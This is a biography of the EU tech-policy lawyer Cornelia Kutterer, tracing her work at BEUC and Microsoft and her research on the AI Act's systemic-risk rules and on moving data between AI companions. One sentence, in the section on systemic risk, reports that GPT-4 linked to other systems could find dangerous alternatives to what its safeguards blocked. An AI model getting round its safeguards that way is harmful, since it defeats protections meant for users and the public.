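# Cornelia Kutterer: a professional biography

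## How did she become a lawyer for European consumers?

Cornelia Kutterer is a German lawyer who has spent most of her career on European technology policy. She began in 1997 as an adviser in the European Parliament, then worked for a fund of the German building industry (1999–2000) and for the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in Brussels (2000–2004). From 2004 to 2008 she headed the legal department of BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation. For the next fifteen years she represented Microsoft's interests to EU lawmakers and officials. Since June 2023 she has been a part-time senior research fellow at MIAI, the Multidisciplinary Institute in Artificial Intelligence at Université Grenoble Alpes. Her research covers the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of these dates come from the CV she gave UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school that appointed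 her adjunct professor in 2024.

Nearly all her jobs have centered on how the EU makes law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal and sends it to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Both can amend the text, and in most fields it becomes law only when both accept the same version. A regulation then applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to write the rules into its own law. The Commission also decides some matters itself, such as whether large mergers may go ahead.

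Companies and consumer bodies try to influence each stage of EU lawmaking. They sit on the Commission's expert groups, publish position papers, write to commissioners, suggest amendments to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and press the governments that vote in the Council. They also speak at hearings, such as the one the Greens in Parliament held in December 2005 on a proposed EU law requiring telecoms firms to store records of their customers' communications. Participants included the European digital rights group EDRi, associations of internet providers and telecoms operators, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDRi, 2005).

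### Training and first posts

German lawyers qualify by passing two state examinations, one at the end of university and one after a period of practical training. Kutterer studied law at Passau from 1989 to 1992, spent an Erasmus year at the Catholic University in Porto and finished her studies in Hamburg. She passed the first examination there in June 1995, specialising in European labour and social law. She passed the second at the Court of Appeals in Rostock in October 1997, which qualified her to work as a judge or a lawyer.

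In July 2003 she completed a master's degree (LL.M.) with distinction in information technology and telecommunications law at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, while working at Cleary Gottlieb in Brussels. Her dissertation was on "Regulating digital music distribution in the European Union". These details come from her own account. Biographies published by Microsoft and the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, match it, though people usually supply such texts themselves.

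Two months after her second examination, she became political adviser to Barbara Weiler, a German Social Democrat MEP. Until May 1999, she advised Weiler on legislation in the legal affairs and employment committees, which examine proposals before the whole Parliament votes.

In June 1999 she moved to Wiesbaden as in-house counsel for international and European affairs at ULAK, the holiday and wage-equalisation fund of the German building industry. She worked on agreements with Belgium, Switzerland and the United Kingdom about tax and posted workers (workers whose employer sends them to a job in another country). By her own account, she also managed the fund's case before the European Court of Justice, *Finalarte* (C-49/98).

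### The holiday fund case

The fund exists because building workers often change employers. A German collective agreement treats all the jobs a worker holds in one year as a single job, so a bricklayer who works for three firms can take the whole year's holiday while employed by the third. The fund compensates the third firm so that employers share the cost of the holiday.

On 1 January 1997 Germany extended the scheme to foreign firms that sent workers to German building sites. Eight employers from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom sent workers that year, according to the European Court of Justice's *Press Release No 52/01* (2001). The fund demanded contributions and information from them, and they objected. Nine cases reached the labour court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the German rules were compatible with the freedom to provide services, which entitles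 a firm in one member state to sell its services in another.

The Court gave judgment on 25 October 2001. It held that the scheme restricted that freedom because it raised foreign firms' costs and paperwork. Germany's declared aim was to protect its own builders from low-wage competition, which the Court does not accept as a justification. Protecting the workers could still justify the scheme, so the Court told the labour court in Wiesbaden to check whether the rules, viewed objectively, helped the posted workers, regardless of the declared aim. The rules would pass if the workers lacked essentially similar protection at home, if the scheme gave them "a genuine benefit which significantly adds to their social protection", and if the burden on employers was proportionate. ULAK still had to prove that the scheme met these conditions.

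The case number dates from 1998, before Kutterer arrived at the fund, and she left in September 2000, thirteen months before the judgment. She can therefore only have handled the middle of the proceeding.

In her profile for Best in Brussels, a guide to consultants, she recalls her in-house part in a "landmark ECJ ruling on the free movement of workers". She does not name the case there, but *Finalarte* is the only one on her CV. Her description is loose, because free movement of workers protects a person who takes a job with an employer in another member state. The builders in *Finalarte* kept their employers, who crossed a border to sell a service. Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law* reproduces the separate treaty article for that situation, which prohibits restrictions on providers established in a different member state from their customer.

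Calling the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 25 October 2001* (2001) a "landmark" is easier to defend. The Court applied the same test to minimum wages for posted workers in January 2002, and the legal database Lexploria lists 33 later citations of the judgment.

By then Kutterer was at the Brussels office of Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton, an American law firm, where she worked from October 2000 to May 2004. She was a professional support attorney, a lawyer whose main task is to keep others informed. She sent clients updates on European regulation, did research for antitrust cases and organised the firm's knowledge of litigation, including a guide to the Court of Justice for practising attorneys. In its biography of her, the Global Solutions Initiative calls her a lawyer for regulatory policy at the firm, a broader title than the one she uses.

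### BEUC

Kutterer joined BEUC, the Brussels umbrella body of national consumer associations, in June 2004. It had 41 member groups in late 2007, according to ClickZ's *What European Consumer Advocates Are Saying About Google/DoubleClick*. Its work now covers subjects from digital services and energy to finance and health care, as Euronews (2024) reported. The EU, whose institutions BEUC lobbies, provided 40% of its funding in 2007, according to Marketing Week's *BEUC calls for investigation into Google's DoubleClick bid*. BEUC's position paper *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) still lists EU co-funding on its cover pages, along with the organisation's number in the register of interest representatives.

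In her UC Law SF CV, Kutterer describes herself as head of BEUC's legal department and says she managed the legal team and built up the organisation's presence in digital policy. Journalists and researchers called her a senior legal adviser in 2004 and still did in 2007. The Microsoft biography gives both roles, describing her as a senior legal adviser who headed the department. The evidence that she ran the department therefore comes from her own CV and later biographies, while her work speaking for BEUC on digital questions is well documented in other people's reports from those years.

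She also lists several Commission expert groups, on digital rights management, the directive on audiovisual media services, RFID (radio tags that identify goods), European contract law, advertising and the information technology industry. Such advice can be slow to turn into rules. On RFID, the Commission consulted the public in 2006 and set up its expert group in June 2007, but issued a non-binding recommendation only in May 2009, nine months after Kutterer had left BEUC. Under the recommendation, shops should generally switch tags off at the till, free of charge, unless the customer asks to keep them working, according to Hunton's *EU Commission Issues Recommendation on RFID Privacy and Data Protection*. BEUC called the recommendation "an important first step", as EDRi's *EU supports RFID with proper protection of consumers' privacy* reported.

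### Copy protection

Her first large subject at BEUC was digital rights management (DRM), which was close to the subject of her dissertation. DRM is technology that controls what buyers can do with a music file or a film, for instance how often they can copy it and on which devices they can play it. Copyright law allows some uses without the owner's permission, such as private copying in many countries, but DRM can block them. According to an analysis published by the Council of Europe, encryption can let whoever applies it decide whether to allow such uses, even after the copyright has expired.

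From March to July 2004, a High Level Group of interested parties prepared a report on DRM for the Commission. Kutterer joined BEUC, the only consumer organisation in the group, in the fourth month of this work. BEUC refused to support two of the report's three chapters, and in September it published its own ten-page paper, which she defended in an interview with INDICARE (2004), a project on consumers and DRM.

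In the report, the industry argued for exclusive rights backed by secure technology and against alternative schemes for compensating rights holders. Kutterer objected that this left out the legal limits on exclusive rights. Her best example was Germany, which came to permit private copying in the 1960s, when rights holders could not in practice enforce a ban. She argued that they could not enforce it because doing so conflicted with the inviolability of the private sphere. If she was right, better technology does not remove the reason for the exception. She agreed with the industry that creative work deserves protection and payment, and said the dispute was over what "adequate protection" means.

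BEUC wanted consumer rights that neither contract terms nor DRM could override, and it urged lawmakers never to make DRM mandatory. Knud Böhle, who conducted the interview for INDICARE, had trouble with the paper's position on private copying. BEUC insisted on the right to make private copies but also wanted a quick end to the levies on recording equipment and blank media that compensate artists for them. It is not obvious how artists would then be paid for these copies.

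In April 2007 Apple announced that it would sell music without DRM, after a deal with the record company EMI, as EDRi noted. Kutterer was one of three contacts for BEUC's *Creative Content Online in the Single Market*, a March 2008 response to the Commission. By then many owners of music rights were selling without DRM, mainly in the United States, and BEUC attributed the change to the market and consumer demand. Breaking DRM remained illegal, even for a buyer who only wanted to play a purchased song on another device. BEUC asked the Commission to drop the legal protection of DRM wherever it hindered interoperability.

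### File-sharing and the criminal law

In November 2005 BEUC took the argument to the public with a Campaign on Consumers' Digital Rights. Kutterer said it launched on 10 November; Beckedahl, in *Interview zu Consumer Digital Rights*, passed on a report that gave the 11th. The campaign claimed six rights for consumers, including privacy, interoperability and a right not to be criminalised, and its petition had more than 4,000 signatures by mid-January, according to EDRi's *BEUC's Campaign on Consumers' Digital Rights* (2006). Its website offered music by 14 artists under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others share a work on set conditions. In her Best in Brussels profile, Kutterer remembers producing a CD with 17 European musicians, which was probably part of the same project, although the numbers differ.

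She set out the reasoning in an article for INDICARE (2005) that December. In 1988 the Commission had defined piracy as copying for commercial purposes and treated home copying separately, but she argued that it no longer made this distinction. A proposal of July 2005 would have made intentional infringement a crime if it happened "on a commercial scale", a phrase the Commission left undefined and did not tie to profit. The proposal might have applied to private file-sharers and, since it also covered incitement, to someone who merely mentioned file-sharing software in an email.

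She connected this to the law on data retention, which governments had justified by the fight against terrorism. The Creative and Media Business Alliance, an industry lobby, wanted the police to have access to the stored records for every criminal offence. Kutterer reasoned that if file-sharing became a crime and the records were open for all crimes, rights holders could use an anti-terrorism law to find people who shared songs. In a third initiative, entertainment companies and internet providers were discussing with the Commission a charter under which providers would warn file-sharers and eventually cut off their connections. Agence Europe's *BEUC reiterates consumer rights in digital environment* (2005) reported BEUC's complaint that the group holding these talks, known as the "Sherpa" group, excluded public interest organisations.

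In her article, Kutterer quoted position papers from November 2005 in which the Alliance argued that a limit to serious offences would hamper enforcement against other crimes, and that data protection should not let infringers hide behind anonymity. Neither side got what it wanted on data retention. Parliament approved the directive on 14 December 2005 by 387 votes to 204, with 30 abstentions, but restricted access to cases of serious crime, which each member state was to define. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid because it interfered disproportionately with privacy. Kutterer had cited Europe's data protection authorities, who had already called its scope disproportionate in 2005. The criminal-law proposal never became law.

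### Google and DoubleClick

In April 2007 Google agreed to buy DoubleClick, which placed and tracked online advertising, for $3.1 billion. In June, BEUC and consumer organisations from Germany, Italy and Spain wrote to the competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes. According to EDRi's *BEUC expresses concern over DoubleClick acquisition by Google* (2007), they feared that Google would monopolise online advertising by combining its dominance in search with DoubleClick's strength in display advertisements. Websites would then have to join Google's network to be commercially viable, and users could hardly avoid sharing their data with it.

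Kutterer said in the Mail & Guardian's *EU consumer group fears Google-DoubleClick union* (2007) that Google and DoubleClick held complementary databases. She said merging them could produce "unmatched databases of profiles" and violate users' privacy rights.

At a Parliament hearing in January 2008, Google's privacy counsel, Peter Fleischer, denied that the merger would create a single database, because the data belonged to DoubleClick's customers, not to DoubleClick. He also accused the critics of forcing a privacy complaint into a merger review. The Dutch MEP Sophie in 't Veld replied that companies want data because it gives them a competitive advantage, so privacy and competition cannot be wholly separate, according to EDRi's *European Parliament hearing on Internet privacy issues* (2008).

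Fleischer's view of the law prevailed. The European Commission (2008) cleared the merger on 11 March after an in-depth investigation. It found that Google and DoubleClick were not competitors at the time and that customers could switch to other suppliers of advertising technology. EDRi's *Google completes the DoubleClick deal after EC clears the acquisition* pointed out that the Commission considered only competition and left out the profiling of users, which BEUC had raised.

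Microsoft was one of the alternative suppliers that reassured the Commission. It had opposed the merger on competition and privacy grounds, and had reportedly lost the bidding for DoubleClick to Google, according to Out-Law News' *Google wins Commission approval, closes DoubleClick deal*. Kutterer left BEUC in August 2008 and joined Microsoft that autumn.

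## What did she do at Microsoft from 2008 to 2023?

In her UC Law SF CV, Kutterer divides her lobbying work at Microsoft, which companies call government affairs, into four posts.

| Dates | Post | Main subjects | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 to January 2011 | Senior manager of EU policy | Consumer affairs, e-commerce, privacy, security, telecoms, online safety | Not given |
| February 2011 to June 2014 | Director of regulatory policy and EU institutional relations | Cloud computing, privacy, security, police access to data, liability of online intermediaries | Not given |
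| July 2014 to February 2017 | Director of EU institutional relations and digital policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Digital single market, data protection reform, cloud computing, audiovisual rules | Four people |
| March 2017 to August 2023 | Senior director for responsible technology and competition | Competition, AI, privacy, platform and content rules, human rights, health | Ten people |

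She lists September 2008 as the start of her first post at Microsoft but October as the start of her time at the company. In her last post there, she also managed a budget of about €1 million.

She uses one title for everything after March 2017, but it probably changed during that time. In May 2018 Microsoft listed her as senior director for privacy and digital policies. By November 2021 her byline on Microsoft's EU policy blog was "Senior Director, Rule of Law, Responsible Tech and Competition". CERRE's *Cornelia Kutterer* shortens this to "Rule of Law & Responsible Tech", and Bruegel's *Cornelia Kutterer* shortens it to "Responsible Tech & Competition". Both describe much the same job, running a team that followed policy on AI, privacy, human rights and online content.

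### Working on a draft law

Before lobbying on a proposal, a company's government affairs staff work out how it would affect the company's products and agree a position with their colleagues. One such proposal during Kutterer's years at Microsoft was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), now the EU's main privacy law. Microsoft initially welcomed the Commission's proposal, saying it would remove inconsistencies between the 27 national systems and make it easier to transfer data.

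Microsoft then made detailed requests in an unsigned article. It wanted the law to distinguish clearly between the organisation that decides why to process personal data (the controller) and one that only decides how (the processor). A cloud company is often the processor for its customers, so this distinction determines which legal duties belong to the company and which belong to its customers. Microsoft also wanted the law to focus more on how organisations use data and less on how they collect it. People cannot foresee every later use when they agree to a privacy notice, and some of those uses might benefit them.

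The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and more proposals followed in January 2017. Microsoft's *Laying the foundations for a data-driven European economy* (2017) urged member states not to use the GDPR's optional clauses to pass diverging rules. It also opposed national laws on where firms must store data. Microsoft was more worried about a proposed regulation on the confidentiality of communications, because its rules would extend to new kinds of service provider. The company warned that this could limit features that process the text of messages, such as reminders about missing email attachments.

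Neither position paper has a named author. Kutterer's CV lists the GDPR and the cloud among her subjects, so she probably contributed to the papers, but there is no way to tell which points were hers.

### Associations, expert groups and scholars

Kutterer also held posts in industry associations, through which companies lobby jointly. From 2009 to 2011 she was vice-president of EDiMA, a Brussels association of internet companies later renamed DOT Europe. In the same years she chaired working groups on privacy and security for two others, DigitalEurope and TechAmerica. DigitalEurope gave her an award for her contribution to cloud policy.

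According to her UC Law SF CV, she joined the Permanent Stakeholders' Group in September 2012, a group of outside experts who advise ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The CV also lists her membership of expert groups run by the centre-right and liberal parties in the European Parliament, the Commission's Industry Forum, and the advisory council of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, in 2021 and 2022.

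Her work with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is better documented. In November 2021, Kutterer and Casper Klynge, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, wrote on the company's blog that Microsoft had supported the organisation's cybercrime project since 2006. She was responsible for that partnership and was an observer on the Council of Europe's AI committee, which negotiated a treaty on AI.

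In December 2021 she sat on a panel with Kristian Bartholin, who ran the secretariat of the committee that prepared for the treaty negotiations. Bartholin expected the negotiations to begin in May 2022, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessments throughout AI lifecycle* (2021), a transcript from the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The committee had proposed that the treaty require states to provide a legal basis for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Bartholin contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which mainly regulates the conditions for putting a system on the market.

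Kutterer also ran Microsoft's European academic programme. According to the description Bruegel published, this involved regular contact with leading European scholars. Her Future of Privacy Forum biography credits her with many programme initiatives on how the law should treat new technologies, but doesn't name any.

### AETHER

Within Microsoft, Kutterer belonged to the privacy subgroup of AETHER ("AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research"), a committee that advises the company on ethical questions about its AI work. She also worked with the Office of Responsible AI, which oversees the company's internal rules on AI, and with engineers on privacy-preserving machine learning, a set of methods for training models while protecting individuals' data.

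The OECD's *Cornelia Kutterer* describes this work in almost the same words as the Future of Privacy Forum's biography, so both probably come from one text, presumably one she wrote. Neither mentions a product or decision that the subgroup influenced.

### Consent and the use of data

Her own views are clearest in the transcripts of two sessions on 12 June 2014 at EuroDIG, an annual European forum on internet governance. The transcripts are rough live captions, so her exact wording is sometimes uncertain.

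The first session, EuroDIG's *Cloud and Big Data* (2014), dealt with the analysis of very large data sets. Kutterer cited Skype's new live translation as an example of the benefits, then argued that debating only privacy and security was too narrow. By combining data from separate sources, an insurer might predict that one customer is more likely than a neighbour to keep paying premiums, and charge that customer less. She expected such predictions to put pressure on social welfare, in which society shares the costs of individuals. She called for "an ethical conversation around data usage", including who is liable for what an algorithm does.

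She also doubted that consent protects people well, although the Parliament had just voted to strengthen it in the draft GDPR. Earlier in the session, Rainer Stenzel, head of the privacy section at the German interior ministry, had raised the practical objection that researchers analysing the records of 100,000 people would have to inform each of them and ask permission, even if they had no interest in any one person. Microsoft expressed the same reservations about consent in its comments on the GDPR.

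Other remarks related more closely to her work at BEUC. She recalled saying in her "former life" as a consumer representative that the United States at least enforced its rules. American companies that break them can be bound by obligations for many years, she said, while European fines had little effect. She also praised a recent opinion from the team of Peter Hustinx, the EU's data protection supervisor, on treating privacy together with consumer and competition law. BEUC had made that connection in the Google–DoubleClick case, and the Commission had rejected it.

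By 2014 the argument also suited Microsoft's business. Kutterer said that advertising made up about 4% of its revenue, compared with 95% of Google's, and that Microsoft did not read Hotmail accounts to choose advertisements. She was less confident that privacy wins customers. Microsoft had set Internet Explorer to send websites a "do not track" request by default. She said that both the advertising industry and consumer groups attacked the company for this, and that talks on a common standard were still unfinished.

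In May 2018 she returned to the ethics of data in *Empowering patients to lead the way on using data*, a post written with Elena Bonfiglioli, a senior director for health at Microsoft. The two argued that the real obstacle to sharing health data was a lack of trust, not the GDPR's strict rules, which had begun to apply four days earlier. They thought patients' organisations were well placed to build that trust.

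The post also announced and advertised Patient Voice, a platform on Microsoft's cloud where groups representing people with bowel disease would control the data and could release combined results to researchers. Bonfiglioli and Kutterer also reported that Microsoft's work with the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi had led to an ethical code on donating data after death.

### Police and intelligence access to data

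In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents describing PRISM, the agency's surveillance programme for obtaining data from Microsoft and other American internet companies. Kutterer defended Microsoft at the second EuroDIG session, *The Internet is broken* (2014).

She disagreed that governments and companies were on one side and users on the other. She said some governments were Microsoft's customers, but the company also had to defend its customers against governments that acted outside the law. It was encrypting more data in transit so that authorities would have to use legal procedures, and it would challenge orders that broke the rules.

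An audience member asked whether Microsoft would leave PRISM and rebuild Skype so that outsiders could check its code. Kutterer answered neither question directly. She said that Microsoft had sued the US government for permission to publish the number of requests it received, and that no national security order had affected its European business customers. At the earlier session, Caspar Bowden, a former colleague who had become a critic of the company, had asked over Twitter whether Microsoft by design held a key for handing over readable data from Azure and Office 365, and she had replied "No".

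In both sessions she cited a New York case in which a court had issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. The company had filed its challenge the previous Friday. Kutterer wanted governments to use mutual legal assistance treaties, under which American prosecutors would ask the Irish authorities for the data. She also warned against "catch 22 laws", which force a company to break one country's law to obey another's. Microsoft won on appeal in 2016, but in 2018 Congress extended such warrants to data held abroad, and the Supreme Court declared the case moot.

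The same questions came up in Europe with the e-Evidence Regulation, which lets authorities in one member state order a company established in another to hand over data. Kutterer signed a post on it alone on 18 March 2021, while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. On Microsoft's blog she made five demands:

- Providers should be able to tell users promptly about a request, unless that would harm the investigation.
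- Authorities should ask a business customer for its data first, and go to the cloud provider only if asking the customer would endanger the investigation.
- They should use the European orders in every cross-border case and not fall back on domestic ones.
- The law should not force a provider to choose between breaking EU law and breaking another country's.
- Providers should have a clear way to contest an order that seems unlawful or too broad.

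She also offered a compromise on when the state issuing an order should have to notify another state. One version required notice only for orders seeking the content of messages, and only when the authorities had reason to believe the target lived in another member state. That would protect people in the riskiest cases without sending the other state too many notices.

The demands were company policy before she signed them. In Microsoft's *E-Evidence* (2019), her colleagues John Frank and Lani Cossette had already called for a right to contest orders and an end to domestic shortcuts. Kutterer recommended Microsoft's *How should the EU regulate access to electronic evidence?* (2021) for further reading. It is a talk with Theodore Christakis, a professor of international law at Université Grenoble Alpes, where she became a researcher two years later.

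The EU adopted the regulation in 2023. Microsoft welcomed it in *e-Evidence* as the first multinational instrument of its kind. It is unknown how much Microsoft's lobbying shaped the final text or what part Kutterer played.

### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by their use, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants. Most of those duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. This is awkward for a general-purpose system, because its developer does not know in advance how customers will use it.

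About six months later Microsoft explained its position in an unsigned post. It gave the example of a restaurant that uses a text analysis service to find praise in customer reviews, which carries little risk. The restaurant could use the same service to scan job applications for key words, which might affect the applicants' fundamental rights. Microsoft said that suppliers often cannot see how customers use their services. It therefore asked for a new role, the "deployer", responsible for putting a system into use, and wanted accountability to lie with whoever is closest to the people affected. It also wanted the duty to monitor a system after its sale to fall on those close to its use.

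Microsoft supported the aims of the act and accepted that suppliers should test their systems, be open about them and have internal controls. It wanted the requirements for high-risk systems to specify outcomes and processes, because it thought detailed instructions would work in some cases and fail in others.

The argument's weakness is that customers also lack information. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model usually cannot inspect the training data or repeat the tests. If most duties fall on that firm, it may be unable to meet them, while the company that could meet them has fewer obligations. Microsoft had a commercial interest in how these duties were divided, since it supplies AI services to other businesses. The final act uses the word "deployer", but that alone does not show that the word was chosen because Microsoft asked for it.

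General-purpose AI became a separate dispute as the negotiations went on. According to June 2023 slides from Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, the Council's draft would have treated such systems much like high-risk ones. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it learned that customers were ignoring those instructions. The Parliament's committees instead introduced a new term, "foundation model".

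Panoptykon thought lobbying by digital companies was the most likely reason for the change, and cited a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying. The objection was that the companies facing the rules had helped to rewrite them. Another possible cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, while the Parliament was still working on its text. Its success drew lawmakers' attention to the models behind such products. The Parliament also gave the makers of foundation models duties of their own, so its version did not clearly favor the industry.

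Microsoft's public argument was still the one about suppliers and deployers, but people other than Kutterer made it for the company. Her name is on none of the six posts on AI policy that Microsoft lists between June 2020 and February 2024. Klynge wrote two, and Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote the June 2023 post on AI governance in Europe. As Microsoft's lead on AI policy for Europe, Kutterer very likely worked on the act, but there is no record of what she said about it to lawmakers.

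The industry was still objecting in the last weeks of the negotiations. On 27 November 2023, three months after Kutterer left Microsoft, a group of technology associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" in the proposals on general-purpose AI and foundation models.

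## What has she researched at MIAI in Grenoble?

Kutterer's part-time fellowship at MIAI began in June 2023, two months before she left Microsoft. Her papers there examine how the AI Act treats general-purpose AI models and whether people can take their data with them when they switch AI assistants.

### MIAI and its AI regulation chair

MIAI, in Grenoble, started in 2019 as one of four AI institutes that the French state chose to fund. The others were in Nice, Paris and Toulouse. Its subjects range from computer hardware to health and law. According to MIAI Cluster, it has set up 79 chairs, which are research programmes with their own teams.

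Kutterer belongs to the Chair on the Legal and Regulatory Implications of Artificial Intelligence, whose page, *What is AI-Regulation?*, lists her as an adjunct senior research fellow. The law professor Théodore Christakis directs the chair. On Microsoft's blog in 2021, Kutterer had recommended his talk on electronic evidence. In June 2025 Christakis and the computer scientist Héber Arcolezi began a larger chair that builds on this one and combines law with technical research. MIAI Cluster lists one of Kutterer's papers among its selected publications.

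Université Grenoble Alpes' *France 2030* (2025) puts MIAI's total budget since 2019 at €212 million, funded by the French National Research Agency, industrial partners and academic partners. The institute has a five-year state grant of €70 million. According to its own undated figures, 55 companies contribute €5.8 million a year. Kutterer's papers on the AI Act credit MIAI and its grant from the research agency, and their author's note mentions her 15 years at Microsoft.

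### From "high" to "systemic" risk

When the Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, they added rules for general-purpose models. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

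A month later, Kutterer (2024) asked in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* whether these rules abandoned the act's original design. The Commission's draft had sorted AI by its use, and the Commission had estimated that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk. Critics said rules for the models themselves departed from this risk-based approach. The final text was not yet public, so she worked from a leaked compromise and called her article a beta version.

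She concluded that lawmakers had widened the approach without giving it up. A systemic risk is not tied to one use, so a list of high-risk uses would miss it. She compared the new tiers to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts some duties on every platform and heavier ones on very large platforms. She also thought the rules would burden a few developers and benefit everyone who builds on their models. In 2021, Microsoft had put more weight on the duties of deployers.

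She found it inconsistent that makers of models trained for a single task, such as classifying images, did not get the same transparency duties, since those models can also contain biased data. A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model still has to obtain the information by contract.

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) sees a different break with the original design. It considers the act's computing-power thresholds a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a technology works. This is a fair objection to Kutterer's conclusion, because two models with the same abilities and uses can fall on different sides of a threshold if one took more computation to train.

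### Measuring capability

Under the act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers), but the provider can rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

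The usual estimate of training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. It would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

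Kutterer expected the threshold to "decay over time", because smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones. Training on more data also takes more operations, so her point is strongest for better data and methods, which can improve a model without adding computation. One of her footnotes defines FLOPs as operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed, but the threshold is based on the total number of operations.

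She also questioned where the number came from. Negotiators had considered values from 10^21 to 10^26. A prominent July 2023 paper had given 10^26 as an example of the level at which a model might show "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Kutterer could not tell whether dangerous capabilities were the same as high-impact ones, or how the EU's lower number related to either.

Benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, are the obvious alternative. Her main example was HELM, a Stanford project that scores language models on seven measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. It showed that broad testing is expensive and depends on access that developers may not give. Scores are also open to dispute because meaning depends on context, and little is known about how competition between research groups affects the results. Kutterer wanted qualified outside researchers to be able to test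 closed models, and noted that the rules on such access were "noticeably lacking".

### What makes a risk systemic

Under the act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

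Kutterer considered what the word "specific" would mean for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI listed disinformation, bias and the spread of weapons among its risks, but most of the listed risks had already appeared in smaller models. The new risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. If "specific" means "new", the strictest rules don't cover most known harms, even if one later grows large enough to affect a whole society.

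She called the definitions tautological because they define high-impact models as those that match the most advanced ones, and systemic risks as those specific to high-impact models. She expected the vagueness to lead more providers to contest their designation.

She looked to a study the Commission had published on Russian disinformation for a clue to how it might measure such risks. Under the study's method, the more dangerous a piece of content was, the fewer people had to see it for it to count as a systemic risk. Kutterer recognised that the method did not transfer directly, because a model's output is not public in the way a post on a platform is.

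She also addressed the dispute between researchers who worry about human extinction and those who think this worry distracts from present harms. She cited work by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who argue that present harms such as disinformation can make an existential catastrophe more likely, even without an AI that matches humans at most tasks. Regulators who accept that argument do not have to choose between the two groups.

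Other scholars have also found the concept of systemic risk unclear. In *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, her colleague Karathanasis examines overlapping terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" and asks whether providers will exploit them. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) call the problem undertheorised and build a framework from finance, complex systems theory, climate change and cybersecurity.

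Kutterer hoped that the Code of Practice could settle many of these questions. But Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the act institutionalises the uncertainty and makes systemic risk a flexible legal category. If so, a code can list particular risks and tests, but providers and the AI Office can still disagree about what the definition covers.

### Codes, standards and open models

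The act lets providers use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Kutterer did not see why companies and civil society groups should work on a code that a standard might soon displace. Standards take years to agree on and may not suit models that vary so much. She suggested using standards for measuring capabilities and codes for reducing risks, because the right way to reduce a risk depends more on the model.

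She acknowledged that codes also have weaknesses. Companies report on themselves, agreeing on a common way to report can be slow, and a code works only if providers cooperate.

She thought the compromise on open-source models was reasonable but crude. Providers that publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture and instructions for use are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Kutterer objected that there was no agreed definition of "open". A developer can keep a model private, offer it only through an online interface, release it in stages or publish everything. She thought lawmakers had missed a chance to consider these degrees of openness, and hoped the code would address them.

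She also saw a possible gap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. If a very large platform or search engine integrated a general-purpose model, the draft presumed that the platform's own risk management satisfied the AI Act, unless significant new risks appeared. Kutterer pointed out that this seemed to assume the platform had developed the model itself. Smaller models could create the same risks on a platform without coming under the strictest AI rules.

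### Changing AI companions

Kutterer (2024), in *What if you move on from your AI companion?*, begins with a scene based on the film *Her*, which she wrote by prompting a language model. A man leaves one AI companion for another, and the old one hands over his preferences, his past conversations and what it has learned about him. Kutterer thought a real user could not count on this, because each of the three relevant EU laws has a gap:

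- The GDPR covers data that a person provides or that a service observes, but not what the service infers from it. A companion's picture of its user consists largely of inferences.
- The Digital Markets Act covers inferred data too, but only for services that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. It was unclear whether AI agents would fit the act's categories.
- The Data Act covers connected devices and the virtual assistants that control them, but not an assistant's other data.

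*What if you move on from your AI companion?* proposes a narrower right for the services where users are most likely to be trapped, with industry working out the technical details in codes of conduct. Her model was the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), an organisation that works on moving data between services. DTI later included the paper in its *Data Portability Compendium*.

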